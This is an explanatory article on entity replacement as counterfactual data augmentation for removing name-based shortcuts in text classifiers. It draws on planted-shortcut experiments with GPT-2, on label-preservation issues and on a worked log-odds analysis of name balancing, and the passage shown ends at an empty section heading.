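# Entity replacement as counterfactual data augmentation against spurious correlations in NLP models

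## How a name becomes a shortcut

Entity replacement swaps one name for another in a language model's training texts and leaves the rest of each text unchanged. The model then trains on the edited copies, usually alongside the originals. An entity here is a named person, organisation, place or similar thing. The purpose is to stop the model from treating a name as evidence for an answer that should depend on the rest of the text.

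In supervised training, people collect texts, label each one (a film review as positive or negative, an online comment as toxic or harmless), and adjust a model's parameters until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Most work now starts from a model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text, and the second round of training, on the labelled examples, is called fine-tuning. This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for a label from bad ones. Using any feature that helps predict the label lowers the training error, so the parameters shift towards using it.

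Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple classifier, with one weight per word, to sentences from movie reviews. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" received large positive weights, but so did "Spielberg", because many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews. "Seagal", the surname of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, received a stronger negative weight than "failure". Such links between a name and a sentiment are spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but are not what the task is about and may not hold elsewhere.

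Wang and Culotta count the link between a word and a label as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. To approximate that judgement from data, they searched for pairs of nearly identical contexts that differed in the word being tested. "Refreshing to see a movie that" and "rare to see a movie that" came from sentences with opposite labels, which suggests that "refreshing" helps determine the label. "Under the direction of spielberg" and "under the direction of kevin" both came from positive sentences, which suggests that "spielberg" does not.

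A spurious correlation in the data becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it to predict, which does not always happen. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) collected surface patterns that predict the labels in a dataset of sentence pairs, edited each pattern out while preserving the meaning, and measured whether a model's prediction changed. One pattern, which paired "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, raised the odds of its associated label tenfold, but neither of the two models they tested depended on it. For film names, there is some evidence that may suggest use. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that "Spielberg" lies among genuinely positive words in the internal representations of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. However, a word's neighbours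 are weaker evidence than an edit that changes the prediction.

Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a classifier that predicts diagnoses from hospital notes. Hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so formatting habits help to predict the diagnosis in the training data. At a new hospital, those habits no longer predict the diagnosis, and accuracy drops. In-distribution accuracy is measured on test data drawn like the training data, with the same spurious correlations, while out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on test data in which those correlations are absent, weaker or reversed. A classifier that relies on "Spielberg" can score well on a random sample of reviews and still fail on the negative reviews of Spielberg films.

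An invented review labeled "positive" reads, "Spielberg keeps the story moving, and the last half hour is superb." If we replace Spielberg's name with Penny Marshall's, the praise is the same, so the review is still positive. This is a fixed-label swap, an entity replacement after which the example keeps its original label. The edited review is a counterfactual, the text as it would have been if one feature had differed. Adding such copies to the training data is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA).

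### Planting a shortcut on purpose

In natural examples, a famous director's name appears with a genre, a budget and a certain vocabulary, so the effect of the name itself is hard to isolate. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) therefore planted their own shortcuts in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. Their dataset, ActorCorr, is built from IMDB film reviews. A name-recognition program finds mentions of actors, and each suitable review becomes a template in which any other actor's name can replace the original. In the standard pairing, Morgan Freeman's name goes into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones.

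Planting a shortcut means replacing names in reviews while keeping the labels fixed. The same edit can create a link between a name and a label or break one, depending on which names go into which reviews.

The classifier was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator. Eshuijs and colleagues put each review into a prompt and fine-tuned the model to continue it with the label. They controlled the shortcut through its frequency, the share of training reviews that contain a planted name, and its purity, the share of those reviews whose label agrees with the name. They report the default frequency as both 0.3% and 0.03%, but 0.3% is correct because it matches 72 reviews out of 24,862.

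The test uses three versions of each review: one with the original actor, one with a correlated actor, whose name is associated with the review's label, and one with an anti-correlated actor, whose name is associated with the opposite label. GPT-2's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

| True label | Correlated actor | Original actor | Anti-correlated actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.78 | 84.09 | 54.30 |
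| Negative | 87.41 | 69.91 | 33.43 |

GPT-2 got only a third of the negative reviews right when the actor's name was one associated with positive reviews, even though the text still contained every complaint. Random guessing would get 50%. In the correlated column, names that matched the label raised accuracy by almost 13 points on positive reviews and more than 17 on negative ones, so a test set with the same planted correlation would make a model that relies on the shortcut seem better at classifying reviews than it is.

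To put the damage into one number, Eshuijs and colleagues use the anti-correlated accuracy change (ACAC). For each label, subtract accuracy with the anti-correlated actor from accuracy with the original actor, then average over the two labels:

$$\text{ACAC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in \{\text{pos},\,\text{neg}\}} \left(\text{Acc}^{(y)}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}^{(y)}_{\text{anti}}\right)$$

The gaps in the table are 29.79 points for positive reviews and 36.48 for negative ones, so the ACAC is about 33. An ACAC of zero would mean that, on average, the misleading name does no harm.

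Averaging is a weakness of ACAC because the gaps are signed and can cancel. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found such a case when they reran ActorCorr in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. When the misleading name was inserted, one of their models, trained with a penalty against unstable features, lost 14.8 points on negative reviews and gained 5.1 points on positive ones, so its ACAC was only 4.9. Reports of ACAC should probably include both gaps.

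GPT-2 relied more on the name when the shortcut was more frequent or purer. In the re-run, the effect of frequency was less clear. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the parameters of DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained only a linear classifier on top. They planted names in 5% of the reviews, with a purity of 100% in one part of the training data and 85% in the other. Accuracy was 75.9% on unmodified reviews, 87.0% with a helpful name and 57.4% with a misleading one. The pattern was the same as in GPT-2, but the ACAC was 18.6, well below GPT-2's 33, even though planted names were about seventeen times as common. The ACAC fell slightly to 16.0 at a frequency of 10% and rose to 29.1 at 25%.

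The two experiments differ in the model, purity and how much of the model was trainable, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Still, frequency alone poorly predicts how much harm a name will do.

### What the model brings with it

Some of the effect may also come from pretraining rather than from the planted reviews. Freeman and Sandler are famous, so their names appear many times in pretraining data. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that unequal associations learned from that data could explain why the effect differs so much between positive and negative reviews. When Eshuijs and colleagues tried other actors, the strength of the shortcut depended on the name, which would fit this explanation.

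Large language models show name effects even without a planted correlation. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested sixteen models on sentences whose correct label doesn't depend on the entity named, changing only the politician, country or company. In one template, a country circulates an ambitious policy plan whose funding claims collapse as soon as partners ask for verification. "Not credible" is the right answer whichever country is named. Yet the models' predictions changed with the name. Larger models had stronger biases, while instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests) reduced them. Fine-tuning therefore rarely starts from a model that treats all names equally, although these biases are not shortcuts learned from one labelled dataset.

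Fine-tuning then adds more shortcuts, in newer models as well as in GPT-2. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they put a marker at the start of every negative IMDB review but no positive ones. On test data balanced across the groups, the smallest model's score fell from about 87% before fine-tuning to about 51% afterwards. This is an extreme case, since the marker predicted the label perfectly and an actor's name hardly ever does. But it shows that training on a task can make a model worse at it when the training data contains an easier way to predict the label.

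### From name to label inside GPT-2

Accuracy figures show that the name matters without showing how. Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the route by which it reaches the prediction.

GPT-2 splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Path patching finds the route by which a name affects the prediction. Researchers run the model on two versions of a review that differ only in the actor's name, then copy one component's output from one run into the other along a single connection, leaving everything else unchanged. If the prediction changes, the model uses information about the name from that connection.

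The name affects the prediction by a fairly simple route. The first MLP layer retrieves features of the actor at the tokens that make up the name. A few attention heads in the model's later layers, which Eshuijs and colleagues call Label Heads, pick up those features and convert them into a push towards "positive" or "negative". This push is present before the model has processed the whole review, so the reviewer's opinion has to overcome it. This would explain the negative reviews in the table, where complaints that are normally enough to produce the right label often failed to outweigh a single name.

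Eshuijs and colleagues then switched these heads off, and the ACAC fell from about 30 points to 6. This is much better evidence that the heads carry the name's influence than an attention pattern would be, since heads that merely reacted to names could be switched off without changing the outcome much. The remaining 6 points suggest that some of the influence takes another path.

This repair requires finding the right heads first. In ActorCorr the experimenters knew which names to look for because they had planted them. For other cases they propose Head-based Token Attribution, which traces what the heads contribute back to particular tokens and can therefore expose a suspicious name. The heads are specific to GPT-2, so anyone who wanted to do the same in a current model would need to search again.

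Entity replacement acts earlier, on the data that the shortcut comes from. The idea grew out of work on gender bias. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu et al., 2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which swaps gendered words such as "man" and "woman" and adds the edited text to the original. *It's All in the Name* (2019) extended the swap to personal names and replaced the original text with the edited text, a variant known as substitution.

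## When changing a name leaves the label unchanged

Augmentation and substitution both copy the old label onto a new text, usually without anyone reading the result. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, did this with comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, and Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, did it across several tasks. The copied label is right if three premises hold:

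- The rest of the text determines the label, so the name isn't needed.
- The edit changes the entity and nothing else.
- The new text is one that could occur.

In many texts all three are plainly true. Qian and colleagues give the example of a review that says Sue's restaurant "was to die for". If Yitong owns the restaurant instead, the praise is the same. Eshuijs and colleagues give a negative example: a reviewer starts a Morgan Freeman film full of excitement and dozes off immediately. The review would be just as negative with any other actor.

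### When the name carries the meaning

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to measure how far a label depends on one feature of a text. Suppose a text with label $y$ consists of a feature $f$ (say, a name) and the rest of its words, $r$. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the label would change if something else stood in the feature's place:

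$$\text{PN}(f, y \mid r) = \Pr\big(Y_{f'} \neq y \,\mid\, f,\, r,\, y\big)$$

Here $f'$ is a random alternative that fits the context, and $Y_{f'}$ is the label the text would have with $f'$ in place of $f$. The PN is about zero for the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant". It is often high for "not", because a sentence usually means something else without it.

Swapping a name while keeping the label is safe when the name's PN is close to zero in that particular text, not just on average across many texts. "Titanic" is irrelevant to the verdict in most film reviews, but Joshi and colleagues give an exception, "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the comparison is the whole verdict. Replacing "Titanic" with another well-loved film would leave the label unchanged, but replacing it with a notorious flop would flip it. The PN also averages over possible replacements,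 so it can be low even if a few pairs of names would change the label.

When a review praises a film because of its actor, replacing the actor's name may or may not change the label. "Worth seeing for Morgan Freeman alone" is praise whoever the actor is, because "worth seeing" gives the verdict. The meaning of "With Morgan Freeman in the lead, you know what you're getting" depends on what the reader thinks of Freeman. Replacing him with Steven Seagal, whose surname had a strongly negative weight in Wang and Culotta's classifier, makes the sentence sound like a complaint. This problem is probably rarer in long reviews than in one-line reviews, because long reviews usually give the verdict more than once.

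Whether a sentence is an insult can also depend on whom it names. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay", which internet users often mean as an insult, with "That's so straight", and call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. The same is true of personal names, since calling a forum moderator "a little Mussolini" is an insult but calling them "a little Mandela" is not.

As a partial remedy, Garg and colleagues tried a version of their training method that pushed the model towards equal predictions on swapped copies only if the original comment was non-toxic. They expect asymmetry to be rarer among these comments, since a comment that attacks nobody will usually stay harmless when the group changes. A swap can still change the correct label, though, for example by turning "a little Mandela" into "a little Mussolini".

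Checking factual claims against the world is the clearest case where changing a name can change the label. "Daniel Radcliffe played Harry Potter" is true, but replacing Daniel Radcliffe with Rupert Grint makes it false. Keeping the label "true" after the swap would add an error to the training data.

Researchers who study the accuracy of automatic summaries deliberately replace names to change the label. To train a program that checks summaries against their sources, *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) takes a correct sentence, replaces an entity in it with another from the source document, and treats the result as having a different meaning. *CLIFF* (2021) makes wrong summaries by replacing names with others of the same type. In one, an owl found in Flintshire becomes an owl found in Bettisfield. The new sentence is fluent and still names a place,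 but its label is now "unfaithful", so replacing a name with another of the same type can change the label.

When the evidence is a document, an editor can change the name in both the document and the text judged against it. *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (2024) replaces every mention of an entity in a document and its summary, for example Daniel Radcliffe with Rupert Grint. If the summary agreed with the document before, it still does. This doesn't work for a claim about the world, because the editor can't change the facts to match the new name.

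### What else changes with the name

Replacing Spielberg with Penny Marshall in the invented review works partly because the review has no pronouns. If it called the film "his best in years", "his" would no longer fit the director, and a reader might think it refers to another man in the text. Eshuijs and colleagues avoid this problem in ActorCorr by replacing actors with others of the same gender.

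Qian and colleagues change the pronouns too. They collected 98,583 human rewrites of short texts and trained a model on them to make similar edits. In one passage, Queen Victoria complains to Melbourne about living with her mother. The rewrite changes her to King Victor and "her mother" to "his mother" throughout. The accompanying question is to whom the monarch complained, and the answer is still Melbourne. The label stays the same even though the edit changes far more than one name, because every change follows from the change of entity.

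It's often unclear which other changes should follow from an edit. Feder and colleagues discuss converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the subject matter counts as a consequence of where the text was written. Entity replacement has the same problem. An editor who moves a hotel review from London to Paris has to decide whether to keep the price in pounds. Feder and colleagues warn that if annotators settle such questions by intuition, it's hard to say what robustness the edited data will provide.

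An ambiguous name can also lead to the wrong edit. "Washington" is a general in "Washington crossed the Delaware", a city in "a flat in Washington" and a government in "Washington rejected the treaty". A program that mistakes the government for a person might produce "Maria Lopez rejected the treaty". The usual safeguard is a type constraint, which allows a name to be replaced only by another of the same type, but it works only if the program has identified the type correctly. Whether the mistake makes the label wrong depends on the task. A positive review will probably still be positive, but the label "lives in" makes no sense if a person's name has replaced the city's.

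Partial names cause a similar problem. *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* replaces the full name and then its parts, so "Radcliffe" alone becomes "Grint". This catches later mentions by surname, but it would also change the runner Paula Radcliffe's name to "Paula Grint" if the same article mentioned her.

Even a grammatically perfect name swap changes more than the person's identity, because names also suggest gender, age, nationality and fame. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this limit in their own edits, which remove a chosen pattern but cannot hold every other property of the text fixed. These side effects are acceptable in a swap that keeps the original label, as long as none of them affects which label is correct.

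### Texts that could occur

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* gives an example in which a program replaced the name of Charlton's coach, Guy Luzon, with another entity from the article, so that "Charlton coach Bordeaux" had spoken to the press. The error did no harm because the aim was to make bad sentences. The same swap would be useless if it were meant to keep the label unchanged, because a label identifying Charlton's coach would no longer make sense.

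An edited text can describe something possible but untrue. Qian and colleagues accept that their edits will not preserve every fact, and give the example of a text about an alternative past in which the first human on the moon was nonbinary. Their King Victor passage has Albert preparing for life as the king's husband, which is historically false, but a reader can still follow the passage and answer the question.

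How strict this premise should be therefore depends on the task. For sentiment labels and questions about a given passage, the text only has to be understandable. Crediting *Jaws* to Penny Marshall makes a review false but leaves its sentiment unchanged. For labels about the real world, the text must also be true. Even coherence is hard to achieve with larger edits. Feder and colleagues doubt that a fluent human could turn a book review into a restaurant review while leaving "everything else" as it was.

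### Three operations that are easy to confuse

Changing the restaurant's owner from Sue to Yitong replaces the name and keeps the label. Two other operations also produce counterfactual training data, but the reason for keeping the label does not apply to either.

In question answering, the name may itself be the answer. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, start from a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War and a passage about its declaration of war on Germany. They replace "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage and change the correct answer to "Taiwan". This is answer substitution. In their notation, a question $q$ with answer $a$ and passage $c$ becomes

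$$(q, a, c) \rightarrow (q, a', c'),$$

where $a'$ is the new name and $c'$ is the passage with $a'$ in place of $a$. People who rated such edits found most of them fluent and answerable.

The same edit can keep or change the label, depending on the question. If the question asks when the United States declared war, the answer is April 1917 whichever of the two countries the passage names, so the edit is a fixed-label swap. The passage alone doesn't show which case applies, so a program that makes the edits has to compare the replaced name with the answer.

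Label-flipping edits change the evidence for the label, whereas a fixed-label swap changes the name and keeps the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became "one of the wildest", and the rating rose from 3 stars to 8. The name, plot and genre stayed the same.

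The term "substituting entities" adds to the confusion because it can also describe edits meant to change the label. Kaushik and colleagues list it as one type of edit they collected for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false or leaves it open. In one example, "Students are inside of a lecture hall" was originally paired with "Students are indoors", which follows from it. To change the label, a worker rewrote the second sentence as "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the first.

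The two kinds of edit also test different abilities. Feder and colleagues distinguish invariance tests, in which an irrelevant change should not change the prediction, from sensitivity tests, in which a small but decisive change should flip it. Fixed-label swaps are invariance tests, and label-flipping edits are sensitivity tests. A classifier that labels every review positive would pass every invariance test, so passing them means little unless the model can also do the task.

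Kaushik and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary reviews did badly on the flipped ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a Bi-LSTM, an older type of neural network.

| Training reviews | Tested on original reviews | Tested on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Revised | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 |

BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, lost less accuracy on the revised reviews. Combining the two sets helped because words that the workers left unedited stopped predicting the label. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* lists "romantic" among the words that simple classifiers had treated as positive, and "horror" among the negative ones. Workers had no reason to edit these words, so in the combined data each appears in a positive and a negative version of the same review. An actor's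 name that the workers leave in place should lose its predictive value in the same way.

However, one flipped copy covers only part of the evidence. When two workers revised the same review, the overlap between the places they edited averaged 25.5%, and fell to 16.2% for the longest reviews. Feder and colleagues add that edits can create new spurious correlations. For example, writers who must avoid negation may all use the same substitute phrase, which then predicts the label instead.

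### When a name is good evidence

A fair objection is that a name can be legitimate evidence. If most reviews of Spielberg's films are positive, a review that mentions Spielberg is more likely to be positive, and someone guessing its sentiment before reading it would use that fact. Standard statistics gives no reason to ignore it, because its tools, as Kaushik and colleagues note, do not separate spurious associations from genuine ones. On this view, entity replacement discards true information.

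Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, accepts that the information is true and asks how long it will stay true. In Eisenstein's words, the sentiment of a film review should be "invariant to (though not independent of)" the identities of its actors. A toy model makes the difference clear. Reviewers write about pizza or sushi, and a number $\alpha$ between $-1$ and $1$ sets how strongly the food goes with the verdict:

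| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Sushi | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

The chance that a pizza review is positive is therefore $(1+\alpha)/2$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, 80% of pizza reviews are positive, so "pizza" helps predict the label, even though changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" never changes it. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, $\alpha$ might be $-0.6$, and only 20% of pizza reviews would be positive. A classifier that had learned to associate "pizza" with positive reviews would then be wrong on 80% of pizza reviews when it had no other evidence, while the meaning of "delicious" would stay the same. Eisenstein argues that such frequencies change from place to place much more readily than the meanings of words.

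A link between a word and a label can vary between settings without being spurious. Feder and colleagues note that "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. The word is still genuine evidence in both cases because it directly affects the verdict. An actor's name usually affects the verdict only through what the reviewer then writes.

Whether a name is legitimate evidence therefore depends on the task and on where people will use the model. A model that reports what a reviewer thought should rely on the reviewer's words over the name, while a model that forecasts how audiences will receive a film has an obvious reason to consider the director. Hospital notes are a harder case, because a doctor who knows that a hospital specialises in a disease will reasonably expect to see more of it there, and a classifier used only in that hospital can rely on the same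 association.

This reply fails when the correlation is stable. If a company trains a classifier on one website's reviews and uses it only on that website, with the same films and reviewers, the name may keep helping, and removing its influence could lower accuracy. The company might still prefer to remove it, even if the total number of errors rises, because the errors caused by relying on the name would fall mostly on people who disagree with the majority, such as those who pan a Spielberg film.

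The reply also fails when the text doesn't determine the label. In "you know what you're getting", the actor's reputation is the only evidence for the label, and a model that ignores it can only guess. Sometimes nobody knows where the model will be used, either. Eisenstein argues that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without knowledge of the domain, so swapping names then means assuming that the correlation will change. That assumption seems reasonable for the sentiment of full-length reviews, but it is much less clear that it holds for diagnosis or forecasting.

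### Checking that labels survive

The easiest way to check whether changing a name affects the label is to think about the task, and Joshi and colleagues consider this enough in many cases. When it isn't, they suggest having a language model fill in alternatives for the word and then collecting new labels for the resulting texts.

Kaushik and colleagues inspected the revised reviews by hand and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Neither worker's revision was acceptable for 60 of the 2,500 original reviews. Three other workers checked each inference pair, and the researchers settled disagreements. They discarded about 9% of the inference data, which suggests that labels are harder to control when they depend on the exact relation between two sentences.

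Ravuru and Srivastava automated most of the writing and checking of edits in *UNMASK*. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote the edits, and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, accepted or rejected each one. On a set of inference examples that people often disagree about, Qwen3-32B matched the majority's judgement 80.3% of the time. A graduate-level reviewer then audited 100 of the edits that Qwen3-32B had accepted.

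| Task | Edits that kept their label |
|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 45 of 50 |
| Comment toxicity | 49 of 50 |
| Total | 94 of 100 |

All five failures in inference were borderline, such as "never" becoming "rarely", and would pass under a more lenient count. However, only one reviewer judged the examples, and 45 passes out of 50 are compatible with a true pass rate from about 79% to 96%. The audit also covers only edits that had already passed the automatic check.

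These minimal edits went beyond name swaps. Some removed mentions of religious or racial groups, while others changed negations or reduced the number of words that two sentences shared. The 94% is at best a rough guide to how often entity replacement keeps the label, because swapping one name for another can't soften "never" to "rarely" but can make a true claim false.

A swap also copies any mistake in the original label. This matters in datasets with many annotation errors, such as TACRED, a collection of sentences labelled with the relation between two entities.

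## What swapped examples do to the training signal

When swapping a name leaves the label correct, the edited copy changes how often each name appears with each label but adds no new evidence about which words express praise or complaint. A classifier that fits its training data closely will rely on the name to the extent that those counts make it useful for predicting the label.

### The name's share of the prediction

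Suppose the label is a reviewer's opinion, and that opinion produces the relevant words in the review, such as "superb" or "I dozed off". The review also names an actor. Some actors appear in better films than others, so names and opinions are correlated. Among reviews with the same label, however, the name doesn't help predict the relevant words. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses this causal model to work out how a shortcut enters a prediction.

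Write $Y=1$ for a positive review and $Y=0$ for a negative one, $w$ for the relevant words and $s$ for the name. The odds of a positive label are its probability divided by the probability of a negative label. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid w,s)}{P(Y=0\mid w,s)}=\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}\cdot\frac{P(w\mid Y=1)}{P(w\mid Y=0)}\cdot\frac{P(s\mid Y=1)}{P(s\mid Y=0)}$$

The words and the name get separate fractions because they are independent once the label is fixed. The first two fractions multiply to the odds given the words alone, so taking logarithms gives

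$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid w,s)}{P(Y=0\mid w,s)}=\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid w)}{P(Y=0\mid w)}+\lambda(s),\qquad \lambda(s)=\log\frac{P(S=s\mid Y=1)}{P(S=s\mid Y=0)}$$

A classifier whose probabilities match the training data exactly therefore adds the same amount, $\lambda(s)$, to the log-odds of every review that contains the name $s$. $\lambda(s)$ is positive if the name is more common among positive reviews than among negative ones, and zero if it is equally common in both. Balancing the names across the labels makes $\lambda(s)$ zero, so the prediction depends only on the other words in the review.

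The derivation holds only if every name occurs with both labels. If an actor's reviews are all positive, the denominator of $\lambda$ is zero, and no amount of complaint in a review can outweigh the name's evidence for a positive label. Sun and Troitskii created this kind of shortcut when they put the marker on every negative review and no positive one.

The assumption that names are independent of the rest of the text within each label is more doubtful. Positive reviews of Spielberg's films probably mention sharks and dinosaurs more often than other positive reviews do. Replacing "Spielberg" leaves those words in the text, and if they are more common in positive reviews, a classifier can still use them as a proxy for the director, even when the names are balanced.

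### Counting one actor's reviews

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, each review names one of ten actors. Actor A appears in 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones, so the odds that a review naming A is positive are 9 to 1, and $\lambda(A)=\ln 9\approx 2.2$.

Suppose the words of a lukewarm negative review, apart from any names, imply a 30% chance that it is positive, or odds of 3 to 7. If the review names A, the odds rise ninefold to 27 to 7, a 79% chance, and the classifier wrongly labels it positive. An emphatic complaint naming A still gets the right label, because a 1% chance rises only to about 8%. In general, the classifier labels a negative review naming A correctly only if the review's other words put the chance of a positive label below 10%.

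Adding copies of A's 100 reviews to the training set, with other actors' names in place of A's, leaves A's name as informative about sentiment as before. No new review names A, so A still has 90 positive and 10 negative reviews. The copies instead change the totals for the other nine actors, from 910 positive and 990 negative reviews to 1,000 of each, which makes their names uninformative as a group.

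To change A's odds, an editor has to put A's name into other reviews. Suppose the editor copies all 2,000 reviews once and picks the new name in each copy at random from the ten actors, including A, with equal probability. About 100 positive and 100 negative copies will name A. Counting the originals, A will then appear in about 190 positive and 110 negative reviews, so the odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. More copies bring the odds closer to even, but the originals keep them slightly positive. With ten copies of each review, A would appear in about 1,090 positive and 1,010 negative texts.

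Replacing the originals with the 2,000 edited reviews removes this residue. A then appears in about 100 reviews of each class, though chance typically shifts each count by about nine. If the program never redraws the name that a review already had, A goes into about 101 positive and 110 negative reviews, because more negative than positive reviews can receive A's name. The swap then leaves a faint correlation in the opposite direction.

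An exact balance is possible without random draws if another actor, B, has the opposite record of 10 positive and 90 negative reviews. The editor swaps A and B in all 200 reviews and keeps both versions. Each actor then has 90 + 10 positive reviews and 10 + 90 negative ones. The totals are equal only because the two records are opposites. If B had started with 50 of each, both actors would have ended up with 140 positive and 60 negative reviews. The names would have been interchangeable, but both would still have predicted a positive label.

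The last column of the table gives the predicted chance of a positive label for the lukewarm review when it names A.

| Training data | Positive texts naming A | Negative texts naming A | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 90 | 10 | 79% |
| Originals plus copies of A's reviews under other names | 90 | 10 | 79% |
| Originals plus one randomly renamed copy of every review | about 190 | about 110 | about 43% |
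| Randomly renamed reviews only | about 100 | about 100 | about 30% |
| Originals plus an A–B exchange | 100 | 100 | 30% |

### The optimum and the trained network

These percentages are the predictions of a classifier that minimizes the training loss by matching the frequencies in its training data exactly. A finite network trained for a limited time on limited data may not learn them. It may learn only part of $\lambda(A)$ from the original reviews, or keep an association from pretraining even after the names are balanced.

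Even so, experiments by Matton and colleagues suggest that balancing has a large effect. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on two tasks with planted shortcuts. In one, the model judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and each example ended with a user's opinion. That opinion was "I think this solution is incorrect" for 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the correct ones. In the other, the model decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and 95% of the attorneys but only 5% of the paralegals were men.

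The researchers then reversed both correlations in the test data. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages over the six models.

| Training data | Mathematics solutions | Attorney or paralegal |
|---|---|---|
| With the shortcut | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Balanced | 0.688 | 0.938 |

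With the shortcut, the models usually ranked a wrong solution above a correct one. The biographies are closer to entity replacement, because names and pronouns express the subject's gender. The source data included only 173 male paralegals, so the balanced set had to include biographies that a language model had rewritten with the other gender.

The mathematics task also shows that a shortcut's strength depends on how often it appears with each label and has little to do with its meaning. The sentence "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct" followed 47.5% of the correct solutions and 2.5% of the wrong ones, so its $\lambda$ was $\ln 19\approx 2.9$, the same as for the sentence that called the solution correct.

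Balanced training probably didn't reach the optimum on the mathematics task, since averaging a shortcut-trained model's predictions over edited versions of each test example scored higher, at 0.745.

The assumed causal direction can also be wrong. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) compares both directions. A reviewer's opinion produces the text, as in the derivation above, but when an annotator reads a comment and marks it as toxic, the text produces the label. A classifier that measures the words perfectly then gains nothing from a correlated name.

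No classifier measures the words perfectly. In the linear model of Kaushik and colleagues, noise in the genuine feature moves some weight onto the spurious one, and they argue that the imperfect representations of a network trained on finite data have the same effect. This misplaced weight is proportional to the strength of the link between the two features. If swapping breaks that link, the weight goes to zero even though the noise remains, which is a reason to swap names in both cases.

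### What a name-blind classifier guarantees

Balance is a property of the training data, but people want the classifier itself to be counterfactually invariant, meaning that it gives the same output for a text and for any version of that text that could have arisen with a different name. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, treat this as a requirement for reliable predictions when the test data differ from the training data. In the decomposition, the optimum is invariant exactly when $\lambda$ is the same for every name.

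Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) prove in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* that the best classifier for data in which the attribute is independent of the label is invariant. Its accuracy stays the same however attributes are paired with labels, as long as the label still produces the relevant content as before, and no other classifier has better worst-case accuracy across these pairings. Their main example is a hospital note whose style depends on the caregiver who wrote it, but the argument also applies to a review and its actor.

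This guarantee covers only the worst case. A classifier that uses A's name will outperform the invariant one wherever A's films remain popular. The proof also assumes that the relevant content can be recovered from the text alone. That assumption fails for "you know what you're getting", where the sentiment depends on the actor's reputation.

To reach this classifier, Feder and colleagues start from an ideal form of augmentation in which every example appears with every value of the attribute. For $N$ examples and $K$ values, the training loss is

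$$\widehat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h)=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell\big(h(\hat{x}_i(c)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}_i(c)$ is the edited version of text $i$ with attribute $c$, $y_i$ is the original label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction by the classifier $h$. In the actor example, each of the 2,000 reviews would be repeated with all ten names, so every actor would appear in 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts, whatever their original counts. Drawing names at random approximates this with fewer texts.

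### Swapping or reweighting

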